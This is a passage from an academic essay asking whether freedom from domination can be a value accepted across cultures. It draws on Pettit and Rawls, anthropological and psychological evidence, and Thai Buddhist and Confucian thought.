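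Shortening the list does not guarantee acceptance, as the response to Rawls shows. Catherine Audard describes attacks on him from both sides. Some critics think his criteria for tolerating non-liberal societies are too relaxed and allow too many limits on human rights. Cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess find his scheme dangerously universalist because it extends a liberal idea of justice to the rest of the world. Rawls had tried hard to avoid this second complaint by not basing his human rights on the claim that all people have equal worth in the eyes of God, or on any theory of human nature, since many hierarchical peoples might reject such doctrines as Western. If a list this short, with so little philosophy behind it, still looks Western to some people, then where a value comes from can matter as much as how much it demands. People may also accept a demanding value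 if the reasons for it are already familiar to them.

People who agree on values may also rank them differently. Shklar grants that most people might agree about right and wrong, but says they differ enormously in how they rank the virtues and vices. For a believer who understands sin as an offence against God, pride must be the worst sin, because it rejects God and gives rise to all the others. Such a person can loathe cruelty and still refuse to put it first. "Cruelty is wrong" is therefore a thinner value than "cruelty is the worst thing we do".

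The same problem affects domination. A traditionalist may concede that it is bad to live at another person's mercy and still care more about keeping families together. Shand reports that Pettit calls freedom from domination a "gateway good", meaning that we can use it to judge how well a society is doing on justice, democracy and sovereignty. To use it this way, people must not only acknowledge the value but also give it enough weight to guide their other judgements, and Shand doubts that they do.

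### Pettit's argument from equal status

Since the value costs people something, they need a reason to accept it. Pettit offers one in *Republicanism Across Cultures* that he intends to hold in any society. The argument has four steps:

1. People have equal status.
2. To enjoy equal status, a person must be able to live among her peers without shame.
3. A person who depends on someone else's indulgence cannot live among her peers in that way.
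4. Freedom from domination is therefore good in every society.

Freedom does not appear until the conclusion. This may help in traditions that say little about liberty, because their members could object to domination as an insult to dignity or honour. When Pettit compares domination with Kolodny's idea of subordination, he likewise sets aside the connection with freedom and still finds many objections to domination.

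The idea of living without shame comes from Adam Smith's remark that a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Sen used this remark in the 1980s to argue that poverty is a lack of capabilities, not of particular goods. Pettit adds that being under another person's power is also a source of shame. For example, a tenant who owns a good shirt may still be ashamed of having to humour his landlord.

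Shame is an awkward basis for a universal argument, however, because people learn from their neighbours what to be ashamed of. In a village that admires obedient wives, a woman might feel ashamed of travelling without permission, and her husband might feel ashamed of having let her. People can also be proud of depending on someone, as a disciple may be of depending on his teacher. So Pettit has to mean, as with the eyeball test, that the person has good reason to feel ashamed, whether or not she does. But a defender of the village's customs will deny that a wife's dependence gives her good reason to be ashamed, and the argument was supposed to convince him that it does.

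Pettit's best reply is probably to point to what dependence makes people do. A tenant flatters his landlord, hides his opinions and watches the landlord's moods. It is hard to think of a tradition that admires flatterers, even one that values obedience. This reply works less well for a wife who would gladly obey her husband even if he could not force her to.

The word "peers" is another difficulty. A low-caste weaver may feel no shame among other weavers even though a landowner can ruin him at will. If only weavers are his peers, he passes the test of shame. The argument protects him from the landowner only if the landowner is also his peer, so it depends mostly on the claim that people have equal status.

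### People who deny equal status

Some defenders of caste hold that birth fixes a person's worth. Pettit's argument gives them no reason to change their minds because it assumes that people have equal worth. Rawls avoided that assumption because he expected hierarchical peoples to reject it. Pettit reaches a stronger conclusion by making it, but fewer people have to accept that conclusion.

Many defenders of patriarchy say instead that men and women have equal worth but that God or nature has given them different tasks. A critic can then ask what the wife's equal worth amounts to if her husband may cancel her journey without giving a reason and she may not cancel his. The defender may answer that their souls are equal and that this has no bearing on who controls travel. That is a serious answer, but even if a husband's task is to lead, it does not obviously follow that nobody should be able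 to overrule him. His wife's relatives could hear her complaint and overrule him, for instance, and he would still be the head of the household. This gives the defender some reason to accept a check on the husband's power, though it may not convince him.

Freedom from domination also has some appeal to a believer in caste, because he does not want to live at anyone's mercy himself. If the governor could seize his estate on a whim, he would complain to other landowners, and much of his complaint would resemble Pettit's arguments. He already thinks that domination is bad for people like him, but he disagrees with Pettit about who else is owed protection from it.

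Walzer thinks that moral progress, so far as we can recognise it, comes less from discovering new principles than from bringing previously excluded people under the old ones, mostly through social criticism and political struggle. On this view, Pettit's argument shows that domination is bad among those whom a society regards as peers. This conditional claim is easier to defend across cultures than an unconditional one. Reformers then have to persuade the society to regard more people as peers, using whatever its own tradition offers, but an aristocrat can accept the conditional claim and still consistently refuse to be persuaded. Shand's remark that many people want to keep their control over others suggests that some would refuse even if they had no argument left.

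Their refusal does not prove Pettit wrong. He concludes that freedom from domination is good in every society, which could be true even if some societies deny it, just as slavery was wrong even where hardly anyone said so. But a common value must also be one that people can come to hold from within their own outlook, and a sound argument may not be enough to make that possible.

In *Republicanism Across Cultures*, Pettit also limits his defense of freedom from domination to relations among citizens, and does not argue for democracy or the sovereignty of peoples. His book *Just Freedom* covers all three. As Shand describes it, the book supplements the eyeball and tough-luck tests with a "straight talking test" for relations between peoples, who should be able to deal with one another as equals.

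The limit makes the argument easier to accept, since a king could agree that none of his subjects should be at another subject's mercy. But the argument as it stands does not condemn the kind despot, and Kazanistan meets its standard if the courts there protect citizens from one another. The argument does cover the wife, because she and her husband are both citizens. One could extend the reasoning to the despot, whose subjects depend on his indulgence at least as much as she depends on her husband's, and in other works Pettit does argue that people must control their government. However, a king who accepted the modest version because it did not threaten his rule might then feel deceived.

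Referring only to citizens also leaves some people out. Roman slaves were not citizens, and neither is a housemaid from abroad whose employer keeps her passport. Pettit elsewhere uses "citizen" broadly, to include more or less permanent residents, which would cover most such people. It might not cover the maid if she is on a two-year visa, even though her employer has more power over her than most husbands have over their wives. An argument meant for every society would be better if it covered everyone who lives under a society's laws.

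## Checking whether people everywhere resist domination

Freedom from domination would be easier to argue for if people everywhere already cared about it. Anthropologists and psychologists have gathered evidence that seems to show they do, but it is easy to confuse three different findings. People may dislike being dominated themselves, they may think nobody should be dominated, or they may rank freedom from domination above other goods, such as peace in the family or obedience to God.

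The landowner who believes in caste only dislikes being dominated himself, since he objects to a governor's power over him but not to his own power over a weaver. The weaver may accept the principle that no one should be dominated and still give it low priority, for instance if she thinks challenging landowners would badly divide the village. People must do more than dislike being dominated for freedom from domination to be a common value, but most of the evidence concerns only that dislike.

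### How followers control their leaders

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm published a well-known cross-cultural survey of this evidence in 1993. He wanted to explain why people in independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred seem to live more or less as political equals, when African great apes and human kingdoms and states have marked hierarchies. Other anthropologists had mostly attributed this equality to circumstances, such as nomads being unable to build up much wealth if they have to carry it. Boehm objected that settled gardeners and herders can be egalitarian too, so no such circumstance explains every case.

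In the passages collected in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm argues that followers keep their leaders weak on purpose because each person dislikes being dominated. In a small community, people can turn this dislike into a shared policy and together control anyone who becomes too assertive, including a leader they chose. Boehm calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the rank and file dominate the leader.

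People usually respond gently at first to someone who tries to dominate them. Lecture notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville list cool greetings, ridicule and open disobedience, then ostracism, desertion, expulsion and execution. In Boehm's examples of killings, Aboriginal Australians in parts of Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them, and the Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because the anthropologist who had studied them did not think they were consciously picking out aggressive people.

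This is strong evidence that people in many small societies dislike being dominated and will take risks to prevent it, but weaker evidence that they think nobody should be dominated. The lecture notes sum up the motive as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Someone who lives by that maxim accepts equality only because he can't dominate others, and the caste-believing landowner could live by it too. Boehm also describes a shared ethos that disapproves of bossiness in general, which is closer to the principle. However, the equality he describes is mainly among adult men, so wives might still be at their husbands' mercy in a band where no man could give orders to another.

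Boehm did not think that all societies share the ethos. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes him as saying that strong chiefdoms, kingdoms and early states are not committed to it, "even though they recognize and deal with power abuse". People in a kingdom may therefore object to a king who robs them without objecting to his having the power to do so. Similarly, people may condemn a cruel husband without objecting to a kindly husband having the same power over his wife. Evidence that people condemn abuse does not show that they object to domination itself.

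### Four African societies

*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how such equality works in four African groups who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering: the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, the San of southern Africa, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. The researchers collected 666 paragraphs about these groups from a large archive of ethnographies whose paragraphs are indexed by topic. One researcher coded each paragraph for practices that keep people equal and discarded the 123 that mentioned none, leaving 543. A second coder went through a tenth of the paragraphs and agreed with her 81.4% of the time.

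The practices fell into six types. The table gives the percentage of each group's paragraphs that mention each type, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Mbuti (160 paragraphs) | Hadza (33) | San (307) | Okiek (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving camp or changing groups | 24 | 48 | 30 | 5 |
| Open access to resources and roles | 29 | 21 | 41 | 26 |
| Sharing and exchange | 24 | 30 | 36 | 19 |
| Leaders without power to coerce | 28 | 58 | 53 | 72 |
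| Group decisions and settling disputes | 46 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Enforcing norms against dominance | 72 | 48 | 45 | 30 |

The percentages reflect what ethnographers wrote about, so they are a poor guide to how equal each group was. The Okiek have the highest percentage for leadership, but Thomson and colleagues found them the least egalitarian of the four. Okiek lineages hold rights over the products of particular land, and councils of elders and circumcised men make decisions.

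The details are more informative than the percentages, and several of them resemble the checks that republicans want. Mbuti, Hadza or San people who find someone overbearing can easily move to another camp, because they own little and have the same access to food elsewhere. This is a strong form of exit, and one ethnographer of the San concluded that because membership in a band is voluntary, obeying its policies is voluntary too. Respected people give advice that nobody has to follow, and some San use their word for "chief" as an insult. Mbuti and San groups make decisions by talking until they agree.

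These practices also bear on whether people outside the republican tradition see anything wrong with unused power. San hunters play down the size of their own kills, and a man who has hunted very well may stop for a while so that others can have their turn. Their neighbours make fun of a hunter who boasts, even though he is feeding them. They seem to be acting early, before a good hunter's reputation gives him power over anyone. If so, they object to power before anyone abuses it, and they did not get the idea from Roman or modern republican thought. But the same behaviour could come from envy or a simple dislike of boasting, and we cannot separate these motives using the ethnographies.

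A republican should also worry about the people who keep leaders in check. After a series of deaths, one Mbuti camp accused a member of witchcraft and forced them to leave. Thomson and colleagues present this as a non-violent way to deal with a perceived threat. Exile is better than death, but the accused was still at the mercy of a group that nobody could overrule, like the newcomer among the racists in Pettit's café. Societies that are good at restraining leaders may do little to protect an unpopular person from everyone else.

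### How far the African evidence goes

The four groups are a poor basis for a claim about people everywhere, because Thomson and colleagues chose them for their importance in the literature on egalitarian societies. They acknowledge that the similarities they found may result from selection bias. Their first, wider search covered 1,280 paragraphs on 73 hunter-gatherer cultures around the world. The 400 paragraphs they coded contained little mention of egalitarianism and more descriptions of hierarchy. But they had searched under headings such as "social stratification", and the results depend a good deal on which cultures and headings are chosen, so the wider search doesn't show that most hunter-gatherers are hierarchical either.

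Two other problems bias the results towards finding equality. Ethnographers are more likely to report a practice, such as mocking boasters, than its absence. Many of these ethnographers had also read one another's theories, so their reports were not independent.

Hunter-gatherers have also practised slavery, the standard case of domination. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites archaeological signs of it on the Pacific Northwest coast of America. The Datoga, who are herders, share territory with the Hadza, trade with them and intermarry. Datoga household heads usually sit on councils and leave physical labour to others, and their first-born sons inherit formal leadership. The Datoga have kept this hierarchy despite their contact with the Hadza. That does not show that the people at the bottom like it, and nobody seems to have asked Datoga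 wives and younger sons whether they would prefer the Hadza arrangement.

Circumstances clearly matter as well. When some San settled in one place, leadership became more centralised and differences in wealth appeared. The Lanoh of Malaysia, who had lived by foraging and trade, moved into larger communities in the late 20th century. Their elders then began to assert more influence over the decisions of younger men and women, and justified this as necessary for cohesion and security. The young people may have disliked this as much as any Hadza would. But the elders ranked cohesion and security above freedom from domination, and we cannot infer from people's dislike of domination whether they would accept that ranking. A mobile life is not strictly necessary for resisting domination, since the Tsimane of Bolivia grow crops and move less than foragers do, yet still decide by consensus and disapprove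 of people who put themselves above others.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, go further and question what the word "egalitarian" should mean. They review societies that anthropologists call egalitarian and find that these are often unequal in seven areas:

- physical abilities and skills
- social connections
- leadership
- gender
- age and knowledge
- property and land
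- reproduction

They propose to call a society egalitarian when circumstances allow most individuals to secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. On this account, equality comes about because people are able to look after their own interests and do so. The definition doesn't require anyone to believe that everyone deserves protection, and because it refers only to "most individuals", some people may go without it.

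### An experiment with the Hadza

*The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 117 Hadza adults. Earlier experiments usually gave people resources and asked whether they wanted to give any away. But in Hadza camps, people often get food by asking for it or taking it, which anthropologists call demand sharing. So the researchers designed a game in which players could also take.

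*Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which each participant sat in private, away from the camp, with a photograph of themselves and a face-down photograph of a campmate whose identity they did not know. A coin flip decided which of the two started with eight tokens and which with four. Each token was worth a dried banana chip. The participant could give tokens, take tokens or leave the split unchanged.

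In Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, 40.9% of participants gave some away when they started with more, and 30% took even more. When they started with less, 58.8% took from the other person, often more than they needed to make things equal. The most common decision in both situations was to take everything, but it made up only a little over 21% of decisions. The outcome came close to equality only when people who had less were able to take.

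Most participants objected to inequality when it hurt them and tolerated it when it helped them. People who dislike being worse off but hold no general principle of equality would be expected to behave this way. But the experiment concerned food, and someone could reject equal shares of food and still think that nobody should have power over others.

The game did, however, create a very small case of unchecked power, because each participant could take a campmate's food without the campmate ever knowing who had done it. Quite a few took all they could. We can't tell whether they thought such power was acceptable, because nobody asked them. But the result fits the republican view that people should not have to depend on goodwill. Stibbard-Hawkes insists that Hadza equality is real. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), he attributes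 it to pressure from neighbours, who demand a share from anyone in camp with a large pile of food, argue with them and sometimes insult them. The researchers removed this pressure by making the game anonymous, and without it many players kept what they could.

Participants with more experience of schooling, wage labour and Swahili culture were somewhat more willing to accept having less than the other person. Smith finds this ironic, and told Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that it results in more inequality because such people are "not willing to take when they have less". They may have lowered their expectations to fit a more unequal world, which would make this an adaptive preference. Or they may have adopted a different idea of property, under which taking someone else's tokens is theft. The effect was modest and fits both explanations, but it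 suggests that the tendency to resist having less is partly learned and that contact with a market economy can weaken it.

### Societies that praise deference

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) found only favourable moral judgements of deference to superiors in ethnographies of 60 societies. If people everywhere thought that nobody should be dominated, we might expect them to be suspicious of deference instead. The researchers searched the ethnographies for passages about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including deference, helping relatives and returning favours. Coders then recorded whether the people described treated the behaviour as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive, and the one exception concerned respect for property.

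This is serious evidence against the idea that everyone sees hierarchy as a necessary evil. It is weaker evidence against the idea that freedom from domination is a common value, because the coding did not distinguish between superiors whom someone can check and those whom nobody can. A young man who gives up his seat to an elder and a serf who obeys a lord out of fear may both count as deferring, but Pettit objects only to the serf's situation. The coders also recorded what people praised, and people can praise deference while having strong views about which superiors deserve it. A society might admire loyal subjects and still tell stories about the justified overthrow of tyrants.

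Thomson and colleagues point out that the age, sex and social position of an ethnographer's informants can bias the record, and that male ethnographers may have had less access to women. Senior men in a village, for example, are likely to tell a visiting scholar that the young should respect their elders. Some of the praise for deference in the archive probably comes from the people who receive that deference. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, since people of low rank also teach their children to be respectful.

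People can respect and follow leaders without giving them power to compel anyone. Ethnographers have found leaders in every society they have studied. In *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, Garfield, Syme and Hagen coded 1,212 passages from 59 mostly nonindustrial populations for 109 features of leaders and followers. They found evidence in most places that leaders are knowledgeable, settle conflicts and receive material and social benefits. Followers generally seemed to gain more than they lost. Coercive authority varied much more, and hunter-gatherers tended to lack it. A defender of freedom from domination therefore need not ask a society to give up leaders or respect for them.

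Followers who benefit may still be dominated, just as the subjects of a kind despot are. Garfield and colleagues found that shamans and other leaders with supernatural reputations both helped people and harmed them. A villager who goes to a healer for a cure, but also believes the healer could make him ill, has good reason to show deference, which would look much the same in an ethnography as ordinary respect. Also, 88.1% of the passages describe male leaders and 2.5% describe female ones, so we can learn little from them about how power works between husbands and wives.

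### Obedience, independence and freedom in surveys

Surveys let researchers ask ordinary people directly. In the best-known, the World Values Survey, interviewers ask the same questions in dozens of countries. For one question, people see a list of eleven qualities that children might learn at home and choose up to five that they consider especially important. The list includes independence and obedience, and the popularity of each differs widely between countries.

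Choosing obedience or independence as a quality for children isn't strong evidence of how someone views domination. A parent can pick both, hoping for a child who listens at six and is self-reliant at twenty. Someone who wants obedient children may still be outraged by an official who expects obedience from adults. Independence, in the sense of managing without help, is also a thick ideal, and a thin value isn't supposed to require such ideals.

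In the survey's 2017–2022 round, interviewers asked people whether freedom or security was more important, and in most countries more people chose security. Unlike nearly all the anthropological evidence, this question concerns priority, and the answers count against assuming that people everywhere put freedom first. But we don't know what people took "freedom" to mean. If they were thinking of the absence of rules, they could consistently prefer security and also want protection from landlords, husbands and police. Protection from other people's power is a kind of security, so a woman who wants a court to stop her husband from forbidding her to travel might reasonably give either answer. Interviewers would learn more by describing the husband's veto and asking whether he should have it, whether anyone should be able to overrule him, and what people would give up to change the law.

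### Autonomy as a psychological need

Psychologists have a different reason for thinking that something like freedom matters to everyone. According to self-determination theory, all human beings need autonomy, competence and close relationships, and their well-being suffers without them. Critics reply that autonomy is a Western preoccupation and matters less in East Asia, where people care more about their ties to others.

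Part of this dispute is about the word "autonomy", which psychologists in this tradition distinguish from independence. Soenens, Park and colleagues (2018), in *The Moderating Role of Vertical Collectivism in South-Korean Adolescents' Perceptions*, explain that independence is how far young people act without relying on their parents, while autonomy is the experience of acting willingly. A daughter can depend on her parents and still be autonomous in this sense if she does what they expect because she has come to see the point of it.

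Separating the two meanings helps explain findings that otherwise look contradictory. Soenens and colleagues cite a study in which children in the United States and China both made more decisions for themselves between the seventh and eighth grades. The increase was larger in the United States, and only the American children's well-being rose with it. In Ghana, teenagers did not see their parents' offers of choices as support for their autonomy, but more as a push towards independence or even separation. But studies in many countries, including one that covered China, Peru, Belgium and the United States, have linked well-being to the feeling of acting willingly.

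Soenens and colleagues ran an experiment with 137 South Korean adolescents, whose average age was 16. Each read a description of a parent asking a child to study more after a poor grade. In one version the parent listened and gave reasons, and in the other the parent applied pressure. As expected, participants found the pressuring parent more controlling and said they would feel less free. Those who strongly believed in family hierarchy and loyalty still saw a difference between the two parents, but a smaller one. They were also more likely to say they would comply. So culture affected how much pressure the adolescents noticed and how they said they would respond, but it didn't make the pressure welcome. This small study of imagined situations in one country can't show much about how people respond over years of family life.

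Tang, Wang and Guerrien (2021), in *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*, compared 510 retired people in China with 170 in France. In both countries, people whose needs were better satisfied tended to act more willingly, and those who acted more willingly tended to have higher well-being. The researchers also tested a prediction by the theory's critics that autonomy would matter more to the French and close relationships more to the Chinese, but the only cultural difference they confirmed was that competence mattered more to the Chinese. The evidence is correlational, and some of the Chinese participants were grandparents whom students had recruited, so they may have been closer to their families than most.

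Other results support the critics. Tang and colleagues mention a study in which German women's well-being was associated with autonomy but not with close relationships, while the reverse was true for Turkish women. On balance, the research suggests that people in very different cultures do better when they act willingly, though perhaps not to the same degree. The evidence that this is universal is stronger than anything the anthropologists offer about domination.

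The finding is about acting willingly, which is different from the freedom from domination that concerns republicans. If the Korean girl agrees with her parents and studies harder, she acts willingly but not independently. Whether her parents dominate her depends on what they could do to her if she refused and who could stop them. If they could take her out of school and marry her off without anyone intervening, they dominate her, even if she studies happily. Someone else might live alone, earn her own money and feel miserable pressure to keep up with her colleagues. She is independent and may be free of domination, but she does not act willingly.

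The research does give people an indirect reason to want checks on power. Pressure seems to harm people in every culture where psychologists have studied it, and those with unchecked power can apply pressure whenever they like. This is a reason to fear what a powerful person might do, but it doesn't show that living under an unused power is bad in itself, as republicans believe and defenders of *secure* non-interference deny. To test that, psychologists would have to compare people who are treated equally well but differ in whether anyone could treat them badly. They could study Iranian marriages, since only some couples write the wife's right to travel into the contract. If wives with kind husbands felt equally free with and without the clause, a republican could still say that their status differed, but would have to admit that the wives themselves did not feel the difference.

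## Looking for grounds in Confucian, Indian, African and Islamic thought

Someone who dislikes being dominated still needs a reason to think that nobody should be, and most people would look for that reason in their own religion or philosophy. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) explains how they could do this and still agree with one another. He borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same norm for different reasons, each drawn from their own outlook. A Buddhist, a Catholic and a Confucian might all want to forbid torture without agreeing on why it is wrong.

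Taylor does not assume that different cultures would express their agreement as a list of rights. Many societies forbid killing, but a right to life adds to the prohibition because it belongs to a person, who can in principle waive it and has a role in enforcing it. Taylor thinks other cultures might adopt this legal form without the Western philosophy of the individual that developed around it, although he suspects both would have to change before everyone could accept them.

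The most important question about domination is who can enforce a superior's duties. Suppose a landlord's religion commands him to treat his tenants kindly, and only his priest may scold him if he does not. The tenants may live well, but they depend on the landlord's conscience and the priest's courage. So finding that a tradition condemns cruel superiors is not enough. We also need to know whether it gives subordinates, or someone who answers to them, a way to stop a superior, and whether everyone has this protection or only some.

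### Buddhist reformers in Thailand

The main example in Taylor's 1999 paper is a reform movement in Thai Buddhism that stresses non-violence and each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment. In his talk at the original workshop, summarised in the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), Taylor compared Buddhist reverence for life with the Western rights tradition. Both protect human life, but a Buddhist can oppose violence without believing in an individual self that owns rights. Sulak Sivaraksa, a leading Thai reformer, grants that the classical texts speak of duties. According to the Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996), he infers the values behind human rights from principles such as *sila*, which he explains as the ability not to exploit oneself or others.

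Thai officials have tried this approach. Anthropologist Don Selby's *Form of Life, Buddhism, and Human Rights* describes the country's first National Human Rights Commission, which was finishing its first year when he began fieldwork in 2002. Most Thais did not know the term "human rights", so two of the commissioners argued that Buddhism had always contained the idea. They relied on the forest monk Buddhadasa, who taught that anyone can in principle reach nirvana at any moment. Official Thai Buddhism puts more weight on merit from past lives, which it uses to explain why some people are rich and others poor, and this suggests that both deserve their position. If nirvana is equally open to everyone, merit no longer justifies treating the poor worse.

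Other monks drew the opposite conclusion from Buddhism. In the 1970s the popular monk Kittiwuttho preached that killing communists earned merit, arguing that anyone who harmed the nation, the religion or the monarchy was not a whole person. McCargo (2004) rejects Charles Keyes's hopeful claim that Buddhist ideas were bringing about a revolution in Thailand. Most Thai Buddhists did not share the commissioners' reading of their religion, though it was a respectable one.

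Their reading also supports equality more clearly than it supports freedom from domination. Two people can be equally close to nirvana even if one is the other's landlord. In the essays translated as *Dhammic Socialism* (1986), Buddhadasa thought a virtuous ruler might govern by "dictatorial" means, so he apparently had no objection to a kind despot. Taylor's published paper raises a similar problem. He notes that the Thai king's moral authority helped to end military violence against demonstrators in 1973 and 1992, and treats this as an alternative to Western legal safeguards. A republican would welcome the king's intervention but point out that nobody could have forced him to intervene.

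Outsiders who search a foreign tradition for support are likely to find what they hoped to find. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen tries to avoid this problem in *Minimalism About Human Rights*. He says a norm need not already be present in a tradition, as long as its members can develop the tradition in a way that supports the norm and makes the tradition more compelling. The Catholic Church, for example, once taught that error has no rights, and that people had dignity because they held to the truth. In the 1960s, the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom by reinterpreting that dignity as requiring that people seek the truth without coercion.

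Catholics did this for themselves, and Cohen leaves it to Confucians and Muslims to decide what the best reading of their own traditions supports. They need to be free to argue in order to do that. At Taylor's workshop, Donald Emmerson pointed out that authoritarian states leave little room for an unforced consensus. If a government can punish people who dispute its reading of Confucius, we can't infer much from their silence about what Confucians accept.

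### Confucian roles, ritual and harmony

Several recent writers connect Confucian thought directly with Pettit's idea of freedom, starting from the Confucian habit of describing people by their relationships. In the role ethics of Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, a person is a daughter, a neighbour, a teacher and a citizen, and becomes good by learning to fill these roles well.

Cohen shows how someone who thinks this way could demand protection. A daughter who has a duty to care for her parents cannot reliably do so if an official can jail her on a whim. She can therefore demand protection from arbitrary arrest because of that duty, without claiming a right to live as she pleases. The argument applies even if the official has so far left her alone, because she cannot count on being free to care for them next year. But it protects only what her duties require. A wife whose tradition tells her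 to obey could use it to demand to visit her sick parents, but perhaps not her sister.

Ritual might offer more, since it binds superiors as well as inferiors. *禮와 비지배의 자유에 관한 일고찰* (2014), a Korean article on freedom from domination, examines the *Liji* and the *Yili*, two Confucian classics on ritual propriety (*li*). It interprets the respect that ritual demands as self-control that keeps people from dominating one another. Ritual also gives others a way to check anyone who tries to dominate. A king who misbehaves at a diplomatic event appears to be trying to dominate other countries. If he breaks the rules at a national ceremony, people may take it as a sign that he means to dominate his subjects, and he may have to resign.

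This idea is appealing because people can see a breach of ritual before it does much harm, just as San camps mock a boastful hunter before he has power over anyone. The article accepts that ritual upholds an order based on age, class, gender and race, but argues that these differences serve to balance power. It is hard to see how they would do so for people at the bottom. The article relies on the opening chapters of the *Liji* for everyday conduct, and according to a well-known line in those chapters, ritual does not extend down to the common people and punishments do not extend up to high officials. Commentators dispute what the line means, but on a plain reading it leaves gentlemen to restrain one another and gives a farmer no way to use ritual to restrain a gentleman.

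Korea under the Joseon dynasty (1392–1897) came close to this. Mower (2026), in *Machiavelli in Korea*, draws on the legal scholar Hahm Pyong-Choon to describe a ruling class that thought virtue guided its own conduct and only common people needed law. It believed it ought to be above the law, and used criminal punishment to dominate everyone else. In the 1890s the reformist newspaper *Dongnip Sinmun* called for an end to class domination and for each person to be independent. Its founder had lived in exile in the United States, so these demands are not clear evidence of a Confucian source.

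Jun-Hyeok Kwak (2022), in *Confucian Role-Ethics with Non-Domination*, admits that role ethics makes hierarchy too easy to accept. He wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many commentators attributed East Asians' compliance with emergency rules to a habit of obedience. Kwak thinks people often complied because they took their roles seriously. He quotes a young Chinese woman in New York who called wearing a mask a civic duty. Her colleagues had asked whether she wore it because she was sick, and she said she felt humiliated and misunderstood.

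But a citizen's sense of duty does not stop a government from abusing emergency powers. Role ethics models society on the family, with rulers as good parents, and Kwak doubts that citizens of a democracy can be content with that. If roles are the only source of what is good, people also have no standard for judging a role itself to be wrong. He therefore adds freedom from domination as a principle to regulate roles, and says he is not trying to derive it from Confucianism. Confucians would still have a Confucian reason to accept it, because a very unequal relationship can deprive the weaker person of the chance to cultivate herself, which is the purpose of roles.

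Pettit (2022), in *Freedom and Harmony*, starts from a different Confucian ideal, harmony. He calls a society harmonious when nobody has good reason to resent others' positions. Anyone who has reason to fear another person's power also has reason to resent it, so a harmonious society cannot contain domination. To make room for reverence towards age and rank, Pettit drops the image of people looking one another in the eye and asks only whether lower standing leaves people vulnerable. He would even allow a society to protect different liberties for men and women, or for old and young, as long as this gave nobody reason to feel vulnerable.

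Pettit says he knows little about the Confucian tradition, and a Confucian might object that he has defined harmony to suit his conclusion. A traditional father might think that a son who resents his authority has failed as a son. Pettit lets local criteria decide what people have reason to resent, which seems to favour the father. However, Pettit suggests looking at what superiors would resent in one another. If a husband would be furious if his brother could cancel his journeys, then by his own criterion his wife may resent his veto over her journeys. If he replies that wives are different, he has to explain why.

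Shaun O'Dwyer expects role ethics to do little for wives. His book *Confucianism's Prospects* (2019) uses *A Doll's House*, which Pettit also uses. According to a review by Jin (2022), O'Dwyer argues that seeing the self as made up of roles and relationships leaves little room for autonomy and does little to change the patriarchal roles that still shape East Asian societies. A Confucian could accept Pettit's complaint that the law gives Nora's husband power over her without believing that Nora has a self apart from her family. But O'Dwyer seems right that role ethics would have given her husband little reason to give up that power.

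Jin replies that O'Dwyer has not shown why a morality centred on individuals should take priority over one centred on the community. He also says that mutual care between parents and children, the framework behind filial piety, has outlived its traditional rituals. This is a fair defence of filial piety, but it does not address Nora's case, because her husband believed he was taking good care of her.

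In South Korea, family law changed mainly because of pressure from outside the Confucian tradition. The civil code used to register each family under a head, normally a man, and a bride moved from her father's register to her husband's. Confucian organisations defended this system as tradition. Women's groups campaigned against it for decades, the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2005, and the system ended in 2008.

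### Remonstrating with a ruler

Confucian thinkers wanted subordinates to speak up. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether obeying his father is enough to make a son filial. Confucius rejects the idea and says that a son must remonstrate with a father who is about to do wrong, as a minister must with a ruler.

When a superior ignores remonstrance, the subordinate's options depend on their relationship. According to the *Liji*, a minister who has remonstrated three times without success should leave, but a son in the same position must follow his father, weeping. In the *Mencius*, a king who asks about the duties of high ministers turns pale when Mencius says that those from the royal family should depose a ruler who has grave faults and ignores repeated warnings. Mencius says ministers from other families should resign in that case.

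Deposing a ruler is a check on his power, but Mencius gives the task to the ruler's own relatives. Resigning is a weaker check, though it might worry a king whose ministers could leave to serve a rival, as they could in Mencius's time. A son can neither depose his father nor resign, so he can only give advice, which his father may ignore.

Joseon Korea made remonstrance an institution by appointing officials to criticise the king. King Yeonsangun killed many of his critics and closed one of their offices. Other officials overthrew him in 1506, too late to protect the critics he had killed. A critic has a real check on a ruler only if the ruler has to answer him and cannot dismiss or punish him. Remonstrance in the classics mostly aims at good treatment by superiors, and gives some protection to people of high rank.

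Modern Confucians can add the missing safeguards, though they disagree about how much autonomy and democracy should come with them. Joseph Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), holds that political authority exists for the good of the people. He thinks embracing virtue willingly and with some reflection has always been part of Confucian ethics, and he would add a moderate degree of personal autonomy as one good among others. He treats rights as a fallback, like those of a married couple, who would never mention them while happy but could each use them if the marriage broke down. Republicans can accept this because the rights are in place before anyone needs them.

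They would have more doubts about Chan's proposal for a second legislative chamber whose members would be chosen by colleagues for their virtue. Mower, writing as a republican, wants something similar for South Korea, where he hopes a merit-based chamber and an elected one would check each other. That depends on whether the elected chamber can overrule the merit-based one.

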